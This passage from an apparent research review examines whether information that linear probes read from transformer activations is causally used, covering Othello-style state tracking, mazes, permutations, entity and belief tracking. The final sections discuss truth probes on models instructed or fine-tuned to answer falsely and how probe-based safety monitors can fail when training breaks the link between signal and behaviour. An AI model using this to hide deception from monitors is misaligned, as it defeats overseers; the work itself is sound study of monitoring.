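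The update rule applies to one token after another, which a transformer with a few layers can't do for a long sequence. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead on versions of Mess3. Attention adds up separate contributions from earlier positions, so it can treat each token only as independent evidence about the current state $S_d$:

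$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s \le d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big],$$

where $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. For the sequence A, B in the earlier example, this gives (0.514, 0.630, −0.145) instead of (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The numbers add up to 1, but one of them is negative, so they can't be probabilities. The feed-forward step has to correct them.

The activations between the two steps form a different fractal from the final one, and the formula predicts its shape. The match is closest when each state produces its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time. The theory also predicts that if the process moves to each other state with probability $x$, attention to a token should be multiplied by $1 - 3x$ for each step of distance. The trained attention weights follow this pattern.

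When $x$ is above one third, the factor is negative, so a token's influence should alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern. As predicted, transformers with one head formed an incomplete belief geometry and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed both. This result links the belief to the network's performance without any edit to the network, although a second head could also help in other ways.

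The final representation may never become exactly Bayesian. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps. The prediction error and the belief probe's error both fell smoothly throughout. But in one run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network converges on an approximation of the ideal beliefs, one that a finite transformer can compute.

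The residual stream has far too few dimensions to give every possible board game position its own. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes at once and combined their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take $5 \times 2 = 10$ and lose no information if the processes are independent. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, although the network had room to use more.

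By the same count, an Othello board, with 64 squares that each have three possible states, needs 128 dimensions, which fit easily within Othello-GPT's 512. But the squares are far from independent, so the theory doesn't guarantee that this form would preserve all the information about the board.

### Do edits confirm the beliefs?

Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether the network uses its beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen ran that test on the same trained network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They edited the activation to encode a different belief and compared the network's new prediction with the one that belief implies. They also compared three ways of finding the directions to edit. Ordinary least squares, which Shai and colleagues used, fits a linear probe as accurately as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. Distributed alignment search selects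 directions whose edits have the right effect, regardless of the probe's accuracy.

| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error of the prediction after an edit | Variance of activations along the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The most accurate probe was useless for editing, while the ridge probe was about 40 times less accurate but worked nearly as well as the search. The formula for a probe's weights explains why. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

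$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between the activation and the belief, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activation along that direction, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations barely vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. In this network, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, small enough to be rounding error, had 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. The smallest edit that changes the probe's reading goes almost entirely into that direction, and the network doesn't respond to it.

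Testing the probe on new sequences didn't expose the problem, because the ordinary probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe even though its edits did nothing. An edit can therefore fail because of the probe used, and the labels can cause a probe to fail in the same way. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by how well the edits work.

The successful edits support the third claim, that changing the belief changes the output, but they don't show that a belief in an earlier layer guides later computation. Emneby and colleagues made them at the network's final normalisation step, after which the network only computes three scores, one for each letter. The prediction depends only on the two independent differences between these scores, so only two directions in the activations can affect it. In Mess3, the correct prediction also carries the same information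 as the belief. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* has the same limitation, because it swaps whole activations after the second and final layer, which amounts to replacing one prediction with another.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, edited earlier layers too. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer language model, long streams of tokens from hidden Markov processes, without further training. They then edited one stream's activation in three ways: replacing all of it with another stream's activation, replacing only its eight main components, or making the smallest change that caused the probe to output the other stream's belief. All three edits could shift the model's predictions towards those implied by the other stream's belief.

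The exception was the first three layers, for a process with slowly changing states and noisy tokens. The belief could already be decoded there with probes, but even copying the whole activation didn't change the prediction as expected. Later layers may restore the real belief, much as they restore the real board in Othello-GPT.

In a weaker model, OLMo-2-1B, probes also recovered the belief well, but copying the whole activation failed altogether. This failure is more informative because copying the whole activation at the last layer makes the model give the prediction it would have given for the other stream. If that prediction doesn't fit the other stream's belief, the model's ordinary predictions don't follow the belief either.

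Dai and colleagues also tested whether Qwen computes beliefs or uses a simpler method. They probed for the results of simpler methods, such as predicting from the latest token alone or from a learned weighting of the last four tokens. For the slow, noisy process, probes easily read the one-token prediction, but copying it had essentially no effect. Among the simpler methods' predictions, the four-token one had the largest effect when copied. They conclude that the model approximates the ideal prediction from a short window of tokens instead of performing full Bayesian updates. Such an approximation correlates strongly with the true belief, so edits along belief directions can succeed whether the model computes the belief or the approximation.

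### Training a network to stop using what it knows

A network can also stop using part of a belief that a probe can still read. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, built processes whose hidden state has two parts. They trained transformers to predict tokens, for which both parts matter, and then trained them further on a task in which only one part affects the reward. To measure how much the networks still used the other part, they compared histories that differed only in that part.

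After further training on labelled examples, a probe would have found almost no change. The portion of the unrewarded part that matters for the next token was still 98% as decodable as before, but the unrewarded part's effect on the network's decisions fell to 15% of its original size. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original network preserved both the information and the network's use of it.

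Li, Zheng and colleagues could erase information only with very long training and strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. Even then, they erased only information that affected neither the reward nor the next token. This fits the earlier explanation of why an unused board persists in Othello-GPT's late layers.

Their best evidence that a model uses what probes find comes from a recurrent network, which passes a single state from each token to the next. They swapped the unrewarded part of the state between two histories and compared the network's later predictions with those of an exact Bayesian calculation after the same swap. Before the further training, the network's predictions changed just as the calculation's did. Afterwards, its response to the component that can't be inferred from the next token fell to 1% of the original, although about half of that component was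 still decodable.

This comes closer than the transformer edits to showing the fourth claim, that the model uses the probed information in ordinary operation. The exchanged values come from real histories, and theory predicts the size of the effect as well as its direction. A recurrent network also has no attention over earlier tokens, so all its information about the past passes through the state that the researchers edited.

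### Programs and swapped meanings

Programs are another kind of sequence with an exact hidden state. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), a transformer learned to predict the text of short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text shows a few examples of the grid before and after each program runs, then the program itself. It never shows the grid at the steps in between, but probes could predict those states from the transformer's activations. The probes became more accurate as training continued.

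As in Othello, the probe might be computing the states itself from activations that record only the instructions. To rule this out, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean, recalculated the intermediate states, and trained new probes to predict them from the same activations. For example, if "move" and "turn right" exchange meanings, the program "move, turn right, move" makes a robot that starts facing north turn right, move, and turn right again.

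| Instruction | Original meaning: position and direction | Swapped meaning: position and direction |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0), north | (0, 0), north |
| move | (0, 1), north | (0, 0), east |
| turn right | (0, 1), east | (1, 0), east |
| move | (1, 1), east | (1, 0), south |

The two languages are equally hard to interpret. If the activations contained only the instructions, the new probes would have to do as much interpretation as the old ones and should be equally accurate. If the network had already computed the robot's real states, only the old probes would benefit. The new probes were less accurate, so the network had done at least part of the interpretation.

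This is a stricter control than Hewitt and Liang's random labels, because the swapped labels follow rules as complex as the real ones. But some swaps would let a probe derive the new labels from the real ones. For example, if "turn left" and "turn right" exchanged meanings, a robot that always started facing north would end up facing the mirror image of its real direction. The examples before each program also include the correct final grids, which may help a probe predict the real intermediate states but not the swapped ones. This would exaggerate the difference between the two.

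The control is called an interventional baseline, but it changes only the labels, never the model's activations. It is unusually good evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the states when it writes the next instruction.

### Beakers and text worlds

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) edited activations in language models that process short English texts. Some describe beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions such as draining or mixing them. Others come from a text adventure game. Linear probes predicted the final contents of a beaker from the activation of a single word. The researchers compared the probes with two baselines, one that always guesses the most common final state and one that assumes nothing has changed. The second baseline serves the same purpose as Garg's record of disc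 placement in Othello, since it gets everything right except the changes.

For the edit, they combined activations from a text in which the first beaker is emptied with activations from another in which the second is emptied. Neither text describes a world in which both are empty, but the model's continuations mostly fitted such a world. This result bears on the third claim, and the inserted values come from real runs rather than from a probe. But the copied activations may encode the event ("someone drained this beaker") instead of the resulting state, and either would often lead to the same continuation. Texts that empty the same beaker in different ways would help distinguish these possibilities.

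The state was also less localised than the edit might suggest. Probes read a beaker's contents only slightly better from words that mention it than from words about other beakers.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tests such models' predictions directly, without probes, and finds that the models either fail to capture the state of the world or don't use it. When the models also received the state during training, they tracked it much better and wrote better text. The two sets of results are compatible, since an edit can influence a model that ordinarily makes poor use of the same information.

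### Mazes

Maze transformers receive a list of open connections between neighbouring cells, a starting cell and a target, and have to write out the path. In 2023, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that a linear probe could reconstruct the whole maze from the activation of a single token. They also found attention heads that respond to which cells are adjacent. (*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes the same findings but credits them to Nolte and colleagues.)

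Decoding a maze is less surprising than decoding an Othello board because the maze input lists every connection. The network must collect these connections in one place, but it doesn't have to infer anything hidden. Whether it uses this collected copy to find its path is a more interesting question.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies et al., 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to two transformers that solve mazes. Sparse autoencoders had recovered single squares poorly in Othello, but in mazes they found features for individual connections. One of the two models used a more complicated code, in which one feature was active for every connection and identified a particular connection only in combination with another feature.

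Switching features on and off changed the paths, which supports the third claim. Switching a connection on worked better than switching one off, as we would expect if the network holds several copies of the information. Later attention heads can also still get the information from the original tokens.

The networks could also handle mazes with more connections than any in training when the researchers added the extra connections by editing features, but they failed when given the same mazes as ordinary input. So the part that finds paths seems to generalise further than the part that converts the input into features. Testing behaviour alone would have shown only that the networks failed on these mazes.

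### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

In the remaining task, a model receives a series of rearrangements of a few objects and has to give their final order. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used this task to find out how language models track a changing state. Five objects have 120 possible orders. The obvious method, applying the rearrangements one at a time, would need a layer for every step, as would replaying an Othello game.

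Permutations allow a shortcut because two rearrangements in a row are always equivalent to a single rearrangement. A network can combine eight rearrangements into four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight. The combined effect of several Othello moves can't be summarized as briefly, because which discs each move flips depends on the board at the time.

Li, Guo and Andreas found that models learn one of two algorithms. The first is this method of combining neighbouring groups. The second starts by computing parity, which is whether the objects have undergone an even or odd number of swaps. Parity is easy to compute because each swap changes it, and it rules out half of the 120 orders. The later layers then combine groups to determine which of the remaining 60 is correct.

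Both algorithms lead to the right order, so a probe on the last layer can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore ran probes and activation swaps at every layer and compared the results with those expected from each algorithm. In models that use the second algorithm, for example, a probe can read parity in early layers, before it can read the full order. Models that learned the first algorithm tended to train faster and generalise better to longer sequences. The researchers could also steer a model towards either algorithm by first training it on a related task that encouraged or discouraged the use of parity.

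The swaps support the third claim, and their agreement with the layer-by-layer probes is some evidence for the fourth, since the probes use unedited runs. The experiments are also relevant to the dispute over whether Othello-GPT follows general rules or many local ones, because they show that training can produce an exact parallel algorithm and that a model can combine one with a heuristic. Many other state-tracking problems reduce to permutations of five objects, but Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use either algorithm to follow situations described in ordinary text.

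## Language models trained on text

Othello probes rely on exact labels that a program can compute from the rules of the game. Ordinary text has no such rules, so researchers who study language models probe for facts they can look up, such as where a city is, or write short texts about small invented worlds whose state they know.

### Places and dates

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama 2, a family of language models, represents where real places are. They gave the models a place name, recorded the activation at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the place's coordinates. Other probes predicted dates for historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines.

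A place's name can reveal its location. "Iowa's Dallas County" contains the state, and many of the New York City entries contain a borough. Garg therefore measured how well a predictor could locate places from spelling alone, using counts of every two- to four-character sequence in the name. The table gives the $R^2$ of this spelling baseline and of the published probes, along with the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the probes close.

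| Names | Spelling floor | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
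| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

For world places, spelling alone scores about two thirds as high as the probes, but the probes still recover most of what spelling misses. For New York City, the probes don't reliably improve on spelling. The smaller model's probe does worse than spelling, and the larger model's score is within the spelling score's margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but a larger model may just make better use of borough names and numbers. In their own tests, probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of the probes' training data, which supports this second explanation.

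The floor means something different here than in Othello, where the input determines the answer. Nobody can work out a town's coordinates from its name without knowing some geography, so the headroom mostly measures what the model learned in training. It doesn't show that the model has a map. If the activations encoded only which country a place is in, a linear probe could still score well by assigning each country its average coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark worried that probes might assemble coordinates from simpler features, so they held out whole regions to test for this. A floor based on each place's country would be harder to beat than one based on spelling, and presumably well above 0.61.

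### True statements and kinds of user

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a single direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement works on others. Garg's baseline for this claim predicts whether a statement is true from its wording alone. Its accuracy is close to 50%, or chance, on most sets of statements, but reaches 99% and 97% on two sets that compare numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than"). A probe trained and tested on either of those two sets therefore gives little evidence for the claim.

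Transfer between sets is more informative because cues from one set's wording usually don't help with another. The table gives accuracy in percent for the four transfers Garg checked.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording floor | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities and countries, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
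| Cities and countries, plain | Cities and countries, negated | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The first two results are strong evidence that the activations encode something close to truth. The other two are mixed, and the failures probably occur because a probe trained only on plain statements about cities can succeed by detecting whether the city and the country belong together. Adding "not" reverses the truth of the statement but leaves the pair unchanged, so this probe would do worse than chance on negated statements, as the 70B model's probe does. Training on both plain and negated statements removes this shortcut. As with the black/white labels in Othello, the researcher's choice of examples helps determine which of several related variables the probe finds.

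Probes for user attributes improve least on their baseline. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes they used for reading were 94% to 98% accurate. A simple baseline classifier that uses only the words of the conversation is 92% to 98% accurate, and no probe clearly beats it on any attribute.

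The model may still have a representation of its user. Two language models wrote the conversations by playing users with given attributes, so the wording reveals those attributes by design. A useful test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal them. Chen and colleagues used a second set of probes to steer the model's behaviour, and all of these scored below the floor. The directions of these probes could still affect the output.

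### Right answers that the model doesn't give

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers inside models that had just given wrong ones. In each prompt, they assigned a word to a key, such as "apple" to KEY1, added filler text, assigned another word to a second key, added more filler, and asked for the first word. In a harder version, they assigned three words in turn to the same key and asked for the first. The answer was always one of about 50 words.

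A model can fail by producing something that isn't one of these words or by choosing the wrong one. Karim and colleagues trained linear probes on cases where Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, chose the wrong word. The scores in the table are percentages, and guessing would score about 2%.

| Task | Filler tokens after each assignment | Model's accuracy | Probe on its wrong choices, middle layer | Probe on its wrong choices, last layer |
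|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 73.9 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 39.0 |
| One key, reassigned | 256 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 35.4 |
| One key, reassigned | 512 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 |

The paper's headline figure of 74% comes from the easiest of the four settings, where the model's wrong choices make up about half of all trials. All four scores are far above chance, so the right word can often be read from the model even when it gives a different one.

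Karim and colleagues describe the right answer as present but not used. They measure the unused part as

$$I(V;H) - I(V;Y),$$

where $V$ is the right answer, $H$ the activation and $Y$ the word the model chooses. Pimentel and colleagues' objection to mutual information applies here too: the prompt contains the answer, so the first term is as large as it can be even where probes find little. The probe's accuracy is the more informative result.

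"Not used" may also be too strong. Only a linear map to the word scores follows the last layer, so the activation there contains whatever produced the scores of all 50 words. If the right word often had the second-highest score, close behind the first, a probe trained only on the model's mistakes could learn to rule out the top word and pick the second. The information would then have affected the scores, but not enough to put the right word first. The study's activation swaps are consistent with this, since in three families of models late attention steps tended to restore the right word and late feed-forward steps tended to displace it. Checking how often the right word came second would help settle this.

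On the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. The failures therefore depend on distance, but repetition also gives the model a fresh copy of the assignment, so the result doesn't show that the model could use the distant copy.

### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

*Decodability is Not Causality* uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break down a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which the researchers had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each. The two top-100 lists share only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

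The researchers then removed 16 features at a time. The table also includes the effect of removing the probe's whole direction, which sets the probe's reading to zero.

| Removed from the activation | Answers that change | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | 100% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
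| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The proportion of changed answers rises to 27% with 54 shared features, compared with 6% for 54 features that rank high only for the probe.

Removing the probe's direction changes nearly a fifth of the answers, so the probe is reading something the model uses. But a feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to its influence on the model. The difference between shared and probe-only features is smaller (12.2% versus 8.5%) when the researchers choose the features on half of the statements and test on the other half. Part of the difference also comes from the selection method, because the researchers chose the shared features partly by how sensitive the output was to them.

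The paper's own figures cast doubt on its conclusion that the shared features contain most of the direction's effect. Removing these features takes away only about 5% of the probe's reading, yet has two thirds of the effect of removing the entire reading. Most of their influence probably comes from components perpendicular to the probe's direction, which the probe can't detect.

Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest either. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The results come from one layer of one model.

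### Facts attached to names

Other experiments have found information that probes can read and that does determine the model's answer. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) studied how a model tracks which fact belongs to whom. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the probes should recover both facts without pairing Alice with Peru.

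A separate probe for each category (names, countries, occupations and foods) finds the words. To pair the words, Feng and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that each activation is roughly the sum of a part for the word and a part that links it to other words. "Alice" and "Laos" have matching link parts, as do "Bob" and "Peru".

They found the directions that carry these links in three steps. First they moved the link parts of both names to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries, so that the model could only guess who lives where. Then they nudged the activations of the names in a direction $x$ and those of the countries in a direction $y$, with opposite signs for the two people. Finally they measured the average probability $F(x,y)$ of the right answers, which is 0.5 without a nudge. The matrix of second derivatives,

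$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y),$$

shows which pairs of nudges restore the link. They kept the 50 most important of the model's 5,120 dimensions.

Swapping this 50-dimensional part between two names made the model exchange the two people's countries. The swap also worked with a third person, although Feng and colleagues had found the directions in texts about two. Swapping along random directions didn't work, and distributed alignment search found directions that didn't work for swaps between the second and third person. Feng and colleagues' method searches for directions that affect the output, so it could in principle have found ones that the model doesn't ordinarily use, but its success with a third person makes this less likely.

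Feng and colleagues then tried to make the model answer wrongly without changing the text. In one test, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In another, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The table gives the percentage of texts for which all six facts were right.

| Text | Condition | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | ordinary | 100 | 97 |
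| Simple sentences | "opposite" instruction | 7 | 98 |
| Short stories | ordinary | 93 | 55 |
| Short stories | "opposite" instruction | 4 | 55 |
| Spanish stories | ordinary | 40 | 26 |
| Spanish stories | "opposite" instruction | 6 | 24 |
| Spanish stories | fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0 | 9 |

The instruction severely degrades the model's answers but barely affects the probes' performance. Fine-tuning degrades both, but the probes still recover many of the facts. Their output has an average overlap of 0.68 with the truth, compared with zero for the model's answers.

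The model may still use the facts in these cases, because it has to represent an answer in order to give the opposite. The same representation may therefore lead to a right reply under one instruction and a wrong one under another. In a third test, on gender stereotypes about occupations, the probes were also biased, though less than the model's answers. The bias seems to enter partly when the model links a person to a gender and partly when it replies.

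### Boxes whose contents change

Unlike the facts about Alice and Bob, an Othello board changes with every move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, using texts about objects in seven boxes. Each text describes what the boxes contain, then describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

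If the model kept track of the contents of all the boxes, a probe on the last token should be able to locate every object. For objects mentioned in the text, linear probes for the right box were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only classified whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model seems to gather the relevant information once the box is specified. Earlier contents of the box were not easier to read from earlier layers, so the model doesn't work through the changes one layer at a time.

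This differs from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, which found the final state of a beaker in the activation of a single word. Part of the reason may be that the study used BART and T5, whose encoders let every word draw on later text, while the models of Tang and colleagues can only draw on earlier text. Different labels might also have worked better, but the models' behaviour supports the conclusion.

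When the text says an object has been removed from a box, probes can detect the removal at two tokens, the object's name and the box number. Tang and colleagues erased this information at each token in turn. Erasing it at the object's name in the earlier layers brought the object back into the model's answer, but erasing it at the box number did not, even though probes had read it slightly better there. This is one of the clearest cases researchers have of a language model using one readable copy of information and not another.

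It also predicts particular mistakes. A mark on the object's name records that the object is gone, but not which box it left. This never matters in the usual test texts, where every object occurs only once, so Tang and colleagues wrote texts in which it does. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object, and the percentage of those failures fixed by erasing the mark at the best layer.

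| New text | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| Removes an object from one box when another holds one too | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

In the first kind of text, the instruction contradicts the description, so a reader might be unsure how to interpret it. The second kind is better evidence because it has one correct answer. These natural errors follow from the mark that the edits had identified. Few experiments on board games have achieved this. Tang and colleagues could not trace how the mark later suppresses the object.

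### What a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced more of the path on a different task. In its stories, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The task is to answer what one of them believes is in a container, or "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

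They hypothesize that the model labels characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance and stores the labels at the word for the drink, rather than carrying the drink itself forward through the story. To answer the question, the model would use the character and the container to find the label of the right drink ("the second one"), and only then retrieve the drink with that label.

To test this, they swapped activations at the last token between two stories. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the answer is coffee. The other story has different drinks, and the answer is the first one, tea. If the last token contains the drink itself, the swap should change the original story's answer to tea. If it contains only the label "first", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

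In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce an answer that is wrong for both stories but follows from the hypothesis. The result also holds when the researchers swap the whole activation, so it doesn't depend on a search for effective directions.

When the story adds that one character can see the other, the model seems to use a further lookup. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story where the character can see the other to one where they can't, which should change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying the sentence about who can see whom worked between layers 10 and 23, and copying the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, only copying both worked, as expected if the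 model has to match a label in one place with a label in the other. The researchers are less sure what information this lookup retrieves. They also tested only stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its failures.

In these experiments, language models use the information that probes can read about the situation in a text, but they don't store it the way Othello-GPT stores its board. The information stays attached to words throughout the text, and the model combines it when a question requires it. This also explains how Feng and colleagues could recover a full set of facts when Tang and colleagues found no complete picture at any one token. Feng and colleagues' probes, rather than the model, combined the information from across the text.

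### What a safety monitor needs

Feng and colleagues suggest using probes as monitors that check a model's activations while it runs. Such a monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies the model's behaviour, even if that signal doesn't cause it. But a by-product can accompany the behaviour in every test and later stop doing so. For example, a monitor that read removals at the box number would agree with the model's answers on the usual texts, but it could go on reporting the right contents while the model left out an object that was still there. Further training can also break the link between a signal and the behaviour. In the experiments on hidden Markov processes by Li, Zheng and colleagues, networks largely stopped using part of a state that remained almost as decodable as before.

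How much this matters depends on the monitor's purpose. A probe used to predict what a model will do has to keep tracking the behaviour when conditions change, and edits can help show whether it reads something the behaviour depends on. A probe used to catch a model giving answers that conflict with its own information should stay accurate even when those answers are false. The truth direction in *Decodability is Not Causality* stayed accurate under the deceptive instruction. It scored a true statement higher than a false one 98% of the time, while only 40% of the model's answers were correct. Comparing the probe's scores with the model's answers would expose many of the false ones, but the scores alone would not show that the model was about to lie.
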